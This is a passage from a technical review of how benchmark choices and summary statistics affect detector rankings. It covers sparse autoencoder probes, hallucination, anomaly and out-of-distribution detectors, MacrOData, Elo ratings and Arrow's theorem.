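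Goodfire, a company that releases its own SAEs, argues that such evaluations use clean labels and little distribution shift, and so may underestimate how well SAEs work in practice. Kantamneni and colleagues tested both flipped labels and changed inputs, but they tested changed inputs on only eight datasets. SAEs could therefore still help under some kind of shift that they didn't try.

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that SAEs also did worse than ordinary linear probes at detecting harmful intent. The two teams share members, so the results aren't fully independent. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) found a similar gap on artificial data whose true features are known. Its best SAE reached an F1 score of about 0.88, compared with 0.974 for ordinary probes. F1 combines precision and the share of positives caught.

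Some studies do report gains from SAE features. According to the survey *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), these gains need not contradict the negative result, because the studies differ in how they combine tokens, select features and build their baselines.

Newer SAEs have done little better on the same 113 datasets. *Shaped SAEs* (2026) introduced a type that beat the available alternatives on another benchmark, SAEBench, but improved only marginally on these datasets. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) found that the sae-probes benchmark was the most reliable of the SAE measures tested, but that even this benchmark separated variants of one SAE design poorly, so a small improvement could go unnoticed.

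### Can anyone predict which hallucination detector will win?

*OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 hallucination detectors on 17 datasets and reported an AUC for each. The full comparison used answers from four language models and grouped the datasets into eight scenarios, such as summarization, code and tool use. If each detector had its own recognizable strengths, the best detector for a scenario on one model's answers should also do well in that scenario on another model's.

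Tool use fits this idea. The detectors SAPLMA and MIND take the top two places there on all four models. Both train a classifier on the language model's activations, using answers labelled as correct or hallucinated. But they are also among the best detectors overall, so these aren't rare wins by a specialized detector.

EigenScore, which measures how much a model's activations vary when it answers the same question several times, is a better test case. On Llama-3.1-8B it ranks only 13th of 17 overall (one of the 16 detectors has two versions) but has the highest mean AUC on code. On Llama-3.2-3B it is second on code, 0.01 points behind the leader. Its code rank falls to fourth on Qwen3-8B and 14th on Qwen3-14B, so "use EigenScore for code" would have been poor advice for some models.

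The published table allows a broader check. We can choose the detector with the best AUC for each scenario on one model, then use those choices on the other three models. The alternative is to use the single detector with the highest mean AUC over the eight scenarios on the first model. The last two columns show how many AUC points the per-scenario choices gain or lose compared with that single detector.

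| Model used to choose | Single detector | Change on that model | Mean change on the other three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | MIND | +4.4 | −1.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | SAPLMA | +2.8 | −2.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | MIND | +1.6 | +0.6 |
| Qwen3-14B | MIND | +2.4 | −0.8 |

The gains on the first model can't be negative, because they come from picking the best scores after the fact. On the other models, matching the detector to the scenario does worse in three cases out of four. Someone with labelled answers from their own model could use those to choose a detector instead, and might do better.

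The one positive result comes mainly from code. There, self-evaluation (asking the model whether its own answer is correct) beats MIND on all four models. This pattern looks usable, but it was found only by looking at the results. Li and colleagues also tested a fifth model, Llama-3.3-70B, on both code datasets, and MIND had the higher mean, 73.1 to 71.9.

Noise may explain much of this instability. Li and colleagues kept a fifth of each dataset for testing. HumanEval, one of the two code datasets, has 164 problems, so its test set has only about 33 answers. The AUCs for Llama-3.1-8B are consistent with a split of 10 answers of one kind and 23 of the other. With that split, an AUC of 70 has a standard error of about 10 points. All the experiments also used a single random seed.

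None of the AUCs in the summary by scenario is below 50, although more than a dozen are between 50 and 51. This is odd, because detectors that are close to guessing should fall below 50 about half the time. It could be because someone reversed a detector's scores whenever its test AUC was below 50. That means taking the better of two test scores, which with 33 answers would give a useless detector an average AUC of about 59.

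*PARALLAX* (2026) checks every hallucination-detection AUC above 85 with a bootstrap interval, a comparison with shuffled labels, and a comparison with a baseline that uses only the text. If a detector is within five points of the text baseline, it may be picking up how the dataset was written instead of a signal inside the model. The bootstrap doesn't correct for selecting the highest scores, because a score that is high by chance on one test set tends to stay high when the same examples are resampled.

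*The Geometry of Lies* (2026) reports how well lie detectors transfer between datasets, as well as an AUC for each dataset. To measure transfer, a detector is trained on one dataset and tested on the others, and the results are averaged. One of the paper's detectors has a mean transfer AUC of about 87. A detector whose wins depend on quirks of its training dataset should do badly on this measure.

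## How much does the ranking depend on the choice of datasets and settings?

The choice of datasets and settings can easily decide which of several detectors of similar quality comes first, but it is much harder to make a weak detector win this way. The table illustrates both points with the five methods from Zhang and colleagues. It shows which method would have had the highest mean AUC if the benchmark had used only some of its four ID datasets, each with its near and far columns.

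| ID datasets included | Highest mean AUC | Lead in points |
|---|---|---|
| All four | RMDS | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10 only | VIM | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-100 only | RMDS | 1.2 |
| ImageNet-200 only | TempScale | 0.5 |
| ImageNet-1K only | EBO | 0.3 |
| All but CIFAR-10 | EBO | 0.1 |
| All but CIFAR-100 | TempScale | 0.1 |
| All but ImageNet-200 | RMDS | 0.6 |
| All but ImageNet-1K | RMDS | 0.4 |

Each ID dataset has a different leader when used alone. Across the 15 possible selections of one or more ID datasets, RMDS leads in six, TempScale in five, VIM and EBO in two each, and MSP in none.

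### Seven anomaly detectors on 690 datasets

*Why Ranking Anomaly Detection Algorithms Isn't as Reliable as You May Think* (Klüttermann, Rutinowski and colleagues, 2026) studied the same problem on a much larger scale. It compared seven anomaly detectors for tables of numbers: KNN, LOF, Isolation Forest, HBOS, PCA, CBLOF and SEAN. All seven are fast enough to repeat the comparison many times. The 690 datasets came from the OddBench collection, with at most 5,000 training and test records from each. Each comparison normally used 100 of these datasets, picked at random.

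They varied four choices, one at a time:

- which datasets to include, and whether to use 25, 100 or 400 of them
- whether to measure AUC or AUPR
- the hyperparameters, meaning settings such as the number of neighbours in KNN
- the random seed

To summarize the effect, they defined rank instability:

rank instability = the mean, over all methods, of the standard deviation of a method's rank across settings

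A method's rank in one setting is its average rank over the datasets. If that average is 3.1 in half the settings and 3.7 in the other half, the method contributes a standard deviation of 0.3.

The average ranks of the seven methods ranged from 3.37 for KNN to 4.88 for CBLOF, so neighbours in the ranking were only 0.25 apart on average. The measured instability was larger than that, at about 0.34. If the ranks vary independently and follow a normal distribution, two methods 0.25 apart would swap places in about three settings out of ten.

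Five of the seven methods each came first in more than 10% of the settings. Klüttermann and colleagues report that trying at most eight random settings was enough to find one in which a competitive method came first. Eight is best read as an average, since a method that wins one setting in eight still has a 34% chance of winning none of eight. Weak methods gained little from searching for a favorable setting, since HBOS came first in one of 1,016 settings and CBLOF in none.

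Hyperparameters and the number of datasets affected the ranking most. The choice between AUC and AUPR mattered less, and the seed hardly mattered. The ranking's instability fell as the number of datasets grew and then levelled off, reaching about 0.2 with roughly 200 datasets, the recommended minimum.

A simple calculation helps to explain the levelling off. If seven equally good methods finish in random order on each dataset, a method's rank on one dataset has a standard deviation of 2. Its average rank over n independent datasets has a standard deviation of 2/√n, which is 0.4 for 25 datasets, 0.2 for 100 and 0.14 for 200. A poor hyperparameter setting can hurt a method on most datasets at once, so its effect doesn't average out in the same way. Even at an instability of 0.2, two methods whose average ranks differ by 0.25 would swap places in about one setting in five.

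The study could understate the problem for newer methods, since deep learning detectors usually have more hyperparameters than these seven and depend on them more. One team's filters were also applied to all the datasets, so two random samples of them probably differ less than the collections in two unrelated papers. But random hyperparameters exaggerate the instability for anyone who uses sensible defaults.

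### How ADBench may favour nearest-neighbour methods

Random sampling can't reveal a bias that affects a whole benchmark. *MACRODATA* (Ding, Klüttermann and colleagues, 2026) describes several problems with ADBench, the standard collection for anomaly detection in tables. ADBench has only 57 datasets, and some are near-duplicates, such as Satellite and Satimage-2. Most methods score above 90 on easy datasets such as BreastW and Thyroid, and below 60 on hard ones such as Yeast and Speech. The Wine dataset has just ten anomalies, too few for a precise AUC.

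Ding and colleagues' main criticism is that ADBench's outliers suit one family of methods. In 2024 a new detector called DTE beat 23 others on ADBench, and KNN, which dates from 2000, came second. FoMo-0D, a model pretrained on synthetic data, later did about as well as KNN. Ding and colleagues found that these three methods detect much the same thing.

DTE treats an outlier as an ordinary record with random noise added to all its features, and estimates how much noise that would take. Suppose the nearest ordinary record is at distance D and there are d features. The likelihood of a noise variance σ² is then roughly proportional to

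σ^(−d) × exp(−D² / 2σ²)

This is largest when σ² = D²/d, so ranking records by estimated noise is the same as ranking them by distance. One version of DTE ranks them by the average squared distance to their k nearest neighbours, while KNN uses the distance to the kth. FoMo-0D learned from artificial outliers with inflated variance, which also tend to lie far from ordinary records.

Distance works well for outliers that are slightly unusual in many features, but can miss those that are very unusual in one. Suppose records have 100 independent features, each with a standard deviation of 1. The squared distance between two ordinary records averages 200, with a standard deviation of 28. Shifting a record by one standard deviation in every feature adds 100 to that average, which is easy to notice, but shifting it by four standard deviations in a single feature adds only 16.

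Ding and colleagues conclude that ADBench consists largely of outliers that stand out across many features. Their evidence is indirect, because they infer what the outliers are like from which methods find them. KNN also had the best average rank in the study of seven detectors, which didn't use ADBench, so its success can't be due only to ADBench's datasets. But it came seventh by average rank against the 14 methods in Ding and colleagues' own comparison.

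Hyperparameters also affect the ADBench ranking. Ding and colleagues reproduce these average ranks from a larger comparison:

| Method | With the recommended k = 5 | With results averaged over values of k |
|---|---|---|
| DTE, nearest-neighbour version | 7.6 | 9.1 |
| KNN | 9.0 | 11.1 |

FoMo-0D has no k to set, and its average rank is 11.9. With k = 5, DTE is significantly better than FoMo-0D (p = 0.016), but the difference is not significant when DTE's results are averaged over k (p = 0.112). Röchner, Klüttermann and colleagues (2025) point out in *We Need to Rethink Benchmarking in Anomaly Detection* that users often have no labelled anomalies with which to choose such settings. The averaged result is the better guide for someone who doesn't know which k to use. The result for k = 5 is fair only if that value was recommended without looking at the same test data.

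### How MacrOData chose its 2,446 datasets

Ding and colleagues' replacement, MacrOData, has three parts. OddBench has 790 datasets with real anomalies such as fraud and equipment faults. OvRBench has 856 classification datasets, in which one class counts as normal and the others supply the outliers. SynBench has 800 artificial datasets with five types of outlier.

OddBench started from TabLib, a collection of 627 million tables from GitHub and the web. The selection had five steps:

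1. Remove unusable columns and rows, and drop tables with fewer than 1,000 records or three numerical columns. This left about 11 million tables, half of them for OddBench.
2. Keep tables in which exactly one value of a category column contains a word such as "fraud", "failure" or "error". Records with that value become the anomalies.
3. Remove duplicates automatically, and require a random forest (a standard classifier) trained on the labels to reach an AUC of at least 60.
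4. Inspect the remaining 2,907 tables by hand. About 1,300 really concerned anomalies, and 790 were left after removing more duplicates.
5. Put half of the normal records in the training set, and the other half in the test set with all the anomalies.

A hundred of the 790 datasets have secret test labels for a public leaderboard, which leaves the 690 that Klüttermann and colleagues used.

For OvRBench, the other half of the tables needed a column called "label" or "target" with two to ten values. The most common value had to cover at least half the records, and it became the normal class. Ding and colleagues then removed records from the other classes until anomalies made up 5% to 20% of the data. Another 201 datasets came from existing classification benchmarks.

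These filters are reasonable, but they probably add their own biases. The random forest check removes datasets whose labels seem unrelated to the features. It also favours datasets whose anomalies resemble each other, because the classifier has to learn from some anomalies to recognize the rest. A dataset whose anomalies are all different could fail this check even if a distance method would find them easily.

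The keyword search favours English-language tables and problems that someone had already named. A value such as "error" may come from a simple rule applied to another column, which would make the anomaly artificially easy to find. Dropping the other category columns and all rows with missing values removes anomalies that show up only there, such as a sensor that stops reporting. Manual inspection found many duplicates that the automatic check had missed, so some related datasets probably remain.

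A fifth of SynBench's datasets use Gaussian mixtures with inflated variance, much like the training data for FoMo-0D. Some of MacrOData's creators also developed FoMo-0D and OutFormer, the method with the best average rank in their comparison. The result could still be right, but it would be stronger evidence if an independent team had chosen the synthetic data.

### Choosing the analysis after seeing the results

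Dehghani, Tay and colleagues (2021), in *The Benchmark Lottery*, argue that a method's success depends partly on whether the accepted benchmark happens to suit it. They ranked about 55 language models on every possible subset of the eight tasks in SuperGLUE, a test of language understanding. The 70 subsets of four tasks produced six different winners and almost 60 different top threes.

Dehghani and colleagues found a similar problem with 32 image models on 19 tasks. The tasks covered natural photographs, specialist images and the structure of scenes, and a different model came first in each category. They also describe how a research community can keep favouring the same kind of method, because reviewers expect results on a familiar benchmark and researchers develop methods that do well on it. In fields without a standard benchmark, authors can choose tasks that suit their method.

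Researchers can also choose how to analyse the results. Nießl, Herrmann and colleagues (2021), in *Over-optimism in benchmark studies and the multiplicity of design and analysis options*, reanalysed a comparison of 13 methods for predicting cancer patients' survival on 18 datasets. They combined these options:

| Choice | Number of options | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Datasets | 9 | all 18, or only those with many patients |
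| Performance measure | 2 | a ranking measure, or one that also checks the predicted probabilities |
| Failed runs | 4 | fill in the method's average, or the score of a random guess |
| Summary | 4 | mean, median, average rank or number of wins |

The 288 combinations gave very different rankings. Eight of the 13 methods came first in at least one combination, and four others ranked second at best. The remaining method, which uses no information about the individual patient, ranked third at best. Ten of the 13 came last or tied for last at least once.

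Few researchers would try all 288 combinations, so Nießl and colleagues simulated a milder form of selective reporting. For each method, they changed one choice at a time and kept the option that gave the best rank. Eight methods reached their best rank across all 288 combinations, and 11 needed at most two changes. A researcher could do this without meaning to cheat, by looking for a better way to handle failed runs only when a favourite method does badly.

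Nießl and colleagues found that the choice of datasets and performance measure usually affected the ranking most. The method of combining results across datasets usually had less influence, although switching from the mean to the median caused the largest single shift in their analysis. Klüttermann and colleagues found a much smaller effect from the measure, probably because AUC and AUPR both depend only on the order of the scores. Nießl and colleagues' two measures are less alike, since one also requires accurate probabilities.

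Choosing among random seeds can also inflate results, even though seeds barely affected the seven anomaly detectors. *Did We Actually Fix It?* (Lyu, 2026) tested detectors with no skill on 250 time series, most with very few anomalous points. A single attempt reached 90% of the best real detector's AUC on 4% of the series. Keeping the best of ten attempts for each series raised this to 25%, and keeping the best of 41 raised it to 60%. For AUPR it was still only 8%, because random scores have low precision when anomalies are rare. Using one seed for all the series would inflate the mean much less, since lucky and unlucky results would mostly cancel.

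### Changing the datasets in OOD detection

No single detector wins throughout the OpenOOD results, and Tajwar and colleagues saw the order of two detectors reverse when the amount of training data changed. *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus* (De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues, 2026) varied the ID dataset much more widely, testing seven detectors on 17 ID datasets with CLIP, which scores how well an image matches each class name. The table gives FPR@95 in percent, with ID as the positive class, so lower is better.

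| ID dataset | MaxLogit | MCM | Mahalanobis | NegLabel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1K | 75 | 61 | 96 | 47 |
| CUB-200 (birds) | 2 | 23 | 2 | 2 |
| EuroSAT (satellite images) | 61 | 98 | 0 | 38 |
| CIFAR-10 | 15 | 18 | 17 | 36 |
| CIFAR-100 | 65 | 83 | 39 | 89 |

MaxLogit uses the strength of the image's best match with a class name, and MCM uses how far that match stands out from the others. Satellite images don't match any class name clearly, so MCM fails on them. NegLabel also compares the image with a list of words unrelated to the class names, and De la Jara and colleagues found that NegLabel picks nearly the same words for every dataset. Those words help on ImageNet-1K but not on CIFAR-100.

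All seven detectors exceeded 80% on at least one ID dataset. In a separate test of five detectors with three vision-language models, the best detector depended on the model in seven of 13 cases. Part of the variation between datasets may come from the test images. Many ID datasets shared the same OOD images, and De la Jara and colleagues didn't remove every image that belonged to an ID class.

*Fi-ImageNet-1k* keeps ImageNet-1K as the ID dataset and varies the OOD data. For each of 11 older OOD datasets, it compares the full set with a small sample from which people had removed images of ImageNet objects. With one strong classifier, switching from the full set to the cleaned sample changed which detector had the lowest FPR@95 on seven of the 11 datasets, and which had the highest AUC on four. Some of these changes may be due to chance, because the cleaned samples contain only 151 to 383 images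 each.

The ranking also depends on how the network was trained. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier describe an earlier study of 21 detectors on 56 versions of one network, each trained differently, in which no detector was best for every version.

Fitting a detector to the OOD data used for testing can reverse a comparison. *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* compares a score with no fitted settings to one that learns a weight for every feature from sample OOD images. On CIFAR-100, the fitted score has an AUC of 94.5 when those samples come from the OOD dataset used in the test, compared with 80.8 for the unfitted score. When the samples come only from other OOD datasets, the fitted score's AUC drops to 74.7. Tuning a single constant on a separate validation dataset, as OpenOOD allows, did not inflate AUC in this way.

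### Does the 200-dataset advice apply to images?

OOD image benchmarks have far fewer than 200 datasets. OpenOOD v1.5 has 22 dataset pairs, and *Fi-ImageNet-1k* compares its new dataset with 14 earlier ones. More images per dataset wouldn't make up for the small number of datasets. When *Fi-ImageNet-1k* cut those 14 datasets to 655 random images each, the ranking of the 21 detectors hardly changed.

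Pairing each of 20 ID datasets with ten OOD datasets would give 200 results, but they would not be independent. If results that share an ID dataset had a correlation of 0.3, the 200 results would carry about as much information as 54 independent ones. Reusing the same OOD datasets across ID datasets would reduce that number further.

The number of datasets needed also depends on how consistently one method beats the other. For an 80% chance of a significant sign test, about 30 independent datasets are enough if one method wins on 75% of them, but about 200 are needed if it wins on 60%. Image benchmarks can therefore identify a method that wins on nearly every dataset, but they can't reliably rank methods that win almost equally often.

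Röchner and colleagues raise a more basic objection to ranking methods over one large collection. They argue that no method will be best for every application, and that researchers should compare methods within scenarios defined by features such as the type of anomaly and the kind of data. A ranking over 200 unrelated datasets could be stable and still be wrong for hospital scans. But each scenario would contain fewer datasets, so its ranking would be less certain unless the methods also behaved more consistently there.

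Smaller collections can also stand in for large ones. *Benchmarking on Tasks That Matter* (2026) treats this as a search for a small set of datasets that preserves the full ranking. MacrOData includes a 50-dataset version of OddBench, chosen so that the mean, spread and skewness of each tested method's AUCs stay close to those on the full collection. This saves computing time, but it requires first running many methods on a large collection, and no such collection exists yet for OOD images. A new kind of detector may also behave differently on the 50 datasets than on the rest, because the selection used only the methods available at the time.

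## Do other summaries avoid these problems?

Other summaries avoid these problems only in part. Most fix one weakness of the mean, average rank or win count but introduce another, and they often rank different methods first. Part of the difficulty is that, by a theorem from voting theory, no rule that uses only ranks can meet a few modest conditions and also keep the order of two methods independent of the other methods being compared.

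### Win rate, Elo, rescaled AUC and Champion Delta

For their MacrOData benchmark, Ding and colleagues avoid averaging raw scores, because the datasets vary so much in difficulty. They report average rank and four other summaries:

- Win rate is the share of pairwise wins described earlier, with ties counting half.
- Elo, a rating system from chess, treats each comparison of two methods on a dataset as a match. Every method starts with 1,000 points, and the winner of a match takes points from the loser.
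- Rescaled AUC stretches the scores on each dataset so that the best method gets 1 and the worst gets 0, then averages them.
- Champion Delta is 1 minus the best method's error on a dataset divided by the method's own error, where the error is 100 minus the AUC. Lower is better, and the best method gets 0.

Champion Delta compares errors, so it counts small gaps heavily when scores are high. A method one AUC point behind the best has a Champion Delta of 50% if the best AUC is 99, but only 5% if the best is 80.

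Applied to the five OOD detectors and eight columns used throughout, three of these summaries pick three different winners:

| Method | Win rate | Rescaled AUC | Champion Delta |
|---|---|---|---|
| TempScale | 0.59 | 0.59 | 13.5% |
| RMDS | 0.56 | 0.66 | 12.5% |
| VIM | 0.56 | 0.53 | 10.2% |
| EBO | 0.50 | 0.57 | 13.3% |
| MSP | 0.28 | 0.43 | 17.4% |

VIM leads on Champion Delta because it wins three far-OOD columns where errors are small. On ImageNet-1K far-OOD, its error is 7.3, about half of MSP's 14.8. Its three last places are on harder near-OOD columns and count less against it.

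Rescaled AUC takes the size of the differences between methods into account, but it depends on the pool of methods as much as average rank does. VIM sets the bottom of the scale in the three columns where it comes last. Without VIM, RMDS becomes the worst method on CIFAR-100 near-OOD, and its rescaled score there drops from 0.87 to 0, although it is less than a point of AUC behind the best method. Over all eight columns, RMDS falls from 0.66 to 0.53 and TempScale rises from 0.59 to 0.64, so TempScale overtakes RMDS.

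### Two leaders on 2,446 datasets

The main MacrOData results use AUPRC instead of AUC. These are eight of the 14 methods:

| Method | Average rank | Win rate | Rescaled AUPRC | Elo | Champion Delta |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OutFormer | 4.84 | 0.69 | 0.854 | 1355 | 29% |
| EGMM | 4.88 | 0.68 | 0.833 | 1535 | 34% |
| TabPFN-OD | 5.22 | 0.66 | 0.822 | 1604 | 26% |
| DTE-NP | 6.12 | 0.59 | 0.783 | 1026 | 44% |
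| LOF | 6.20 | 0.58 | 0.773 | 1265 | 44% |
| FoMo-0D | 6.20 | 0.59 | 0.800 | 1283 | 39% |
| OCSVM | 8.15 | 0.44 | 0.724 | 370 | 52% |
| NPT-AD | 11.44 | 0.19 | 0.517 | 55 | 58% |

OutFormer, a network pretrained for outlier detection, leads on average rank, win rate and rescaled AUPRC. TabPFN-OD, which flags records whose features are hard to predict from one another, leads on Elo and Champion Delta. EGMM, which averages several Gaussian mixture models, is only 0.04 behind OutFormer on average rank. When detectors are ranked by AUC instead, EGMM has the best average rank, 4.76 against OutFormer's 4.97.

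Win rate is average rank on another scale, so the agreement between the two adds no evidence for OutFormer. The published win rates differ slightly from what the average ranks imply, perhaps because of how the calculation treats ties or missing results, but the two measures put the methods in almost the same order.

TabPFN-OD's overall lead on Champion Delta (lower is better) comes entirely from the synthetic datasets, where it scores 29% and OutFormer scores 41%. OutFormer does better on both collections of real data, scoring 23% against TabPFN-OD's 26% on OddBench and 21% against 23% on OvRBench. Someone choosing a detector for real data would therefore learn more from the separate results than from the combined figure.

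The rescaled scores also need caution, because some of them can't have come from the published formula. In the AUC results on synthetic data, NPT-AD has an average rank of 13.55 out of 14, so it must have come last on at least 55% of the datasets. The formula gives the last-placed method 0, so NPT-AD's mean could be at most 0.45, but the table lists 0.664. Dividing each method's score by the best score on the dataset would give figures closer to the published ones.

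### Elo depends on the order of the matches

After each match, Elo adjusts a method's rating by

32 × (result − expected result)

where the result is 1 for a win, ½ for a tie and 0 for a loss. The expected result is 1 / (1 + 10^(d/400)), where d is the opponent's rating minus the method's own. Beating a strong opponent therefore earns more points than beating a weak one.

Suppose methods A and B each win five of ten datasets. If A wins the first five and B the last five, B finishes with about 1,025 points and A with 975. If B's wins come first, the ratings are reversed. The later wins earn more points because the opponent's rating has risen by then.

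After many datasets, the early results have almost no effect on the ratings. Each of the 14 MacrOData methods plays 13 matches per dataset, and against equally rated opponents those matches remove nearly half the influence of all earlier results. The influence fades more slowly when ratings are far apart, but a few hundred datasets are still more than enough to erase it.

The published ratings fit this pattern:

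| Method | OddBench only | OvRBench only | SynBench only | All datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN-OD | 929 | 877 | 1601 | 1604 |
| EGMM | 1135 | 1195 | 1538 | 1535 |
| OutFormer | 1180 | 1039 | 1356 | 1355 |
| OCSVM | 1180 | 1127 | 370 | 370 |

For all 14 methods, the overall Elo rating is within three points of the rating on SynBench, the synthetic collection. Ding and colleagues don't give the order of the matches, but this would happen if the synthetic datasets came last. The overall ratings would then contain almost no information about the real datasets, which make up two thirds of the benchmark.

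Even on the synthetic data alone, Elo rates TabPFN-OD above OutFormer, while average rank puts OutFormer ahead, 3.34 to 3.51. TabPFN-OD has the better average rank on four of SynBench's five outlier types, but on the Gaussian type its average rank is 8.40 and OutFormer's is 1.34. Elo would rate TabPFN-OD higher if a run of non-Gaussian datasets came last in the sequence.

A researcher can remove the effect of match order by fitting all the Elo ratings at once, so that each method's expected number of wins equals its actual number. But in a complete results matrix, where every method meets every other on every dataset, these ratings put the methods in the same order as win rate, and therefore as average rank. Elo is more useful when methods have faced different opponents.

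### When two summaries agree

Schuetz, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *OpenMHC*, report a case with much less disagreement. They compared models on data from phones and watches in three kinds of task: predicting health and behaviour, filling gaps in sensor data, and forecasting the next 24 hours. They ranked the models by average rank and by a skill score:

skill score = 1 − geometric mean of (model's error / reference model's error)

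A skill score of 0.2 means an error 20% lower than the reference model's, on a geometric average.

| Task | First on both summaries | Second by average rank | Second by skill score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction | LSM-2 | MultiRocket | XGBoost |
| Filling gaps | LSM-2-Sparse | LSM-2 | LSM-2 |
| Forecasting | Chronos-2, fine-tuned | Chronos-2 | Chronos-2 |

The summaries agree that LSM-2 is the best at prediction because it leads by a wide margin. Its average rank is 2.43, more than one place ahead of MultiRocket's 3.53, and its skill score is 16.5% against XGBoost's 12.3%. MultiRocket and XGBoost are only 0.12 ranks apart, so which of them comes second depends on the summary.

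Schuetz and colleagues also tried three reference models and three limits on extreme error ratios for each kind of task. The top three stayed the same in all 27 combinations. This is limited support for the ranking, because without the limits, changing the reference model multiplies every model's average ratio by the same number and can't alter the order. The standard limits affected at most 1.8% of the ratios. In a more demanding check, they replaced AUPRC with AUC for the yes-or-no predictions, and the order by average rank stayed the same.

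Adding another model doesn't change existing skill scores, as long as the reference stays the same. But every halving of the error counts equally in the skill score, whether from 40 to 20 or from 0.2 to 0.1. In the OOD example, with MSP as the reference, VIM has the highest skill score, 9.4%, although its mean AUC is fourth of the five.

### Trimming the extremes

The interquartile mean drops the lowest and highest quarters of a method's scores and averages the rest. It is meant to keep a few outlier tasks from dominating the mean, a concern that Gordienko and colleagues attribute to Agarwal and colleagues (2021).

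Suppose two methods have these AUCs on eight datasets, each sorted from lowest to highest:

| Method | AUCs | Mean | Interquartile mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50, 81, 82, 83, 84, 85, 86, 89 | 80.0 | 83.5 |
| B | 77, 79, 80, 80, 81, 81, 82, 83 | 80.4 | 80.5 |

B has the higher mean because A failed on one dataset. The interquartile mean leaves out that result and is three points higher for A. It would be the same even if A's lowest AUC were 0, which could badly mislead someone who has to use A on similar data.

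The interquartile mean can also average different datasets for different methods. In the OOD example, EBO has the highest interquartile mean, at 85.12, followed by VIM at 85.08. EBO's mean includes its ImageNet-1K far-OOD score, but VIM's excludes that dataset because it is one of VIM's two best. The comparison therefore loses the main advantage of testing all methods on the same data. Taking the interquartile mean of the differences between two methods would restore that advantage, but only for one pair at a time.

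### Performance profiles

A performance profile is a curve instead of a single number. One common kind plots, for each value of t, the share of datasets on which a method comes within t points of the best method. Suppose method A has the best AUC on three of four datasets and falls 12 points short on the fourth, where method B is best. B falls short by 1, 1 and 2 points on the other three.

| Within this many points of the best | A | B |
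|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | 25% |
| 1 | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 75% | 100% |
| 12 | 100% | 100% |

The first row gives the share of datasets each method won, including ties for first place. A method's largest shortfall is the point where its curve reaches 100%. Together, these show that A wins more often and B is safer, which neither a win count nor a mean would show alone.

The curves cross, so the profile doesn't show which method is better overall. The area between each curve and the 100% line equals that method's average shortfall, which is 3 points for A and 1 point for B. Ranking methods by this area always gives the same order as ranking them by mean AUC.

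In the OOD example, a profile shows a strength of EBO that the other summaries don't show. EBO wins only one column, but it is never more than about 3.2 points behind the best of the five. At their worst, the other four trail the best by between 5.1 points (TempScale) and 7.5 points (MSP).

This kind of profile depends on which methods are compared, because a new method can become the best on some datasets. Plotting the share of datasets on which a method's AUC exceeds a fixed level, such as 90, avoids this. But the result then depends on how difficult the datasets are as well as how good the method is.

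### The Multiple Comparison Matrix

Ismail-Fawaz and colleagues designed the Multiple Comparison Matrix to put pairs of methods first. Each cell compares the row's method with the column's and contains the mean difference in score, the numbers of wins, ties and losses, and a Wilcoxon p-value. A shorter version has rows only for the methods under study. For TempScale in the OOD example, that gives:

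| TempScale against | RMDS | EBO | VIM | MSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean difference in AUC points | −0.145 | −0.035 | +0.546 | +0.800 |
| Wins / ties / losses | 5 / 0 / 3 | 3 / 0 / 5 | 3 / 0 / 5 | 8 / 0 / 0 |
| p-value | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.008 |

TempScale beats RMDS more often than not but has the lower mean. It loses to VIM more often than not but has the higher mean. Only the comparison with MSP is clear. Adding another method to the table would not change the results for any existing pair.

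In their example, Ismail-Fawaz and colleagues compare five time-series classifiers on 108 datasets. MultiROCKET beats H-InceptionTime on 60 datasets, ties on 12 and loses on 36, and its mean accuracy is 1.3 percentage points higher. The p-value is 0.0149, and the matrix shows the cell in bold because the p-value is below 0.05. With the Holm correction, the threshold for this pair is 0.0125, so a critical difference diagram of the same five classifiers joins the two as not significantly different.

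The matrix does not correct for the number of pairs, which keeps each result stable but allows more false findings. Ismail-Fawaz and colleagues argue that a proper correction would also have to count every variant that the researchers tried and discarded, which is rarely possible. They suggest reading the p-value as a description of how strongly two sets of scores differ on the benchmark, not as a prediction for new datasets. They reason that developers often choose and tune their methods on the same benchmark, so its datasets aren't a fresh sample.

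The number of pairs is a practical limit, since the 35 methods in the RankOOD comparison would make 595. The pairwise results also may not give an overall order. For example, RMDS, VIM and TempScale each beat one of the other two and lose to the other. The rows are sorted by mean score, so reading them as a ranking relies on the mean again.

### Arrow's theorem for benchmarks

Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, treat a benchmark as an election, with datasets as voters and methods as candidates. Each dataset ranks the methods, and a rule combines these rankings into one. Kenneth Arrow's theorem of 1950 then implies that, with at least three methods, no such rule can meet all four of these conditions:

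1. **No dictator.** No single dataset decides the order of every pair of methods.
2. **Pareto efficiency.** If every dataset ranks A above B, the overall ranking does too.
3. **Independence of irrelevant alternatives.** The overall order of A and B depends only on how each dataset orders A and B.
4. **Universality.** The rule produces a ranking for every possible combination of dataset rankings.

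Average rank and win rate meet every condition except independence. Ranking all methods by their results on one chosen dataset meets every condition except the first.

Zhang and Hardt give an example with nine tasks. Three models, here called A, B and C, have these rankings, and a fourth, D, joins later without changing the order of the first three on any task:

| Number of tasks | Ranking of A, B and C | Ranking with D |
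|---|---|---|
| 4 | A, B, C | A, B, D, C |
| 3 | B, C, A | B, D, C, A |
| 2 | C, A, B | C, A, B, D |

A beats B on six of the nine tasks, B beats C on seven and C beats A on five. These majorities form a cycle, so any overall ranking must contradict at least one of them. Win rate ties A and B at ten pairwise wins each. When D is added, it beats A on three tasks and never beats B, so B has 19 wins and A has 16 (the paper prints 17). B now ranks above A, although A still beats B on six tasks.

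The theorem means that no rank-based rule can guarantee good behaviour before anyone has seen the results. A rule can still work well on particular results. For example, if the methods rank in the same order on every dataset, any sensible rule works.

### Diverse tasks and unstable rankings

Zhang and Hardt measured two properties to see how much this problem affects real benchmarks. Diversity is 0 if all tasks rank the models identically and close to 1 if the rankings look random. Sensitivity is the largest shift in the overall ranking that they could produce by making changes that should be irrelevant.

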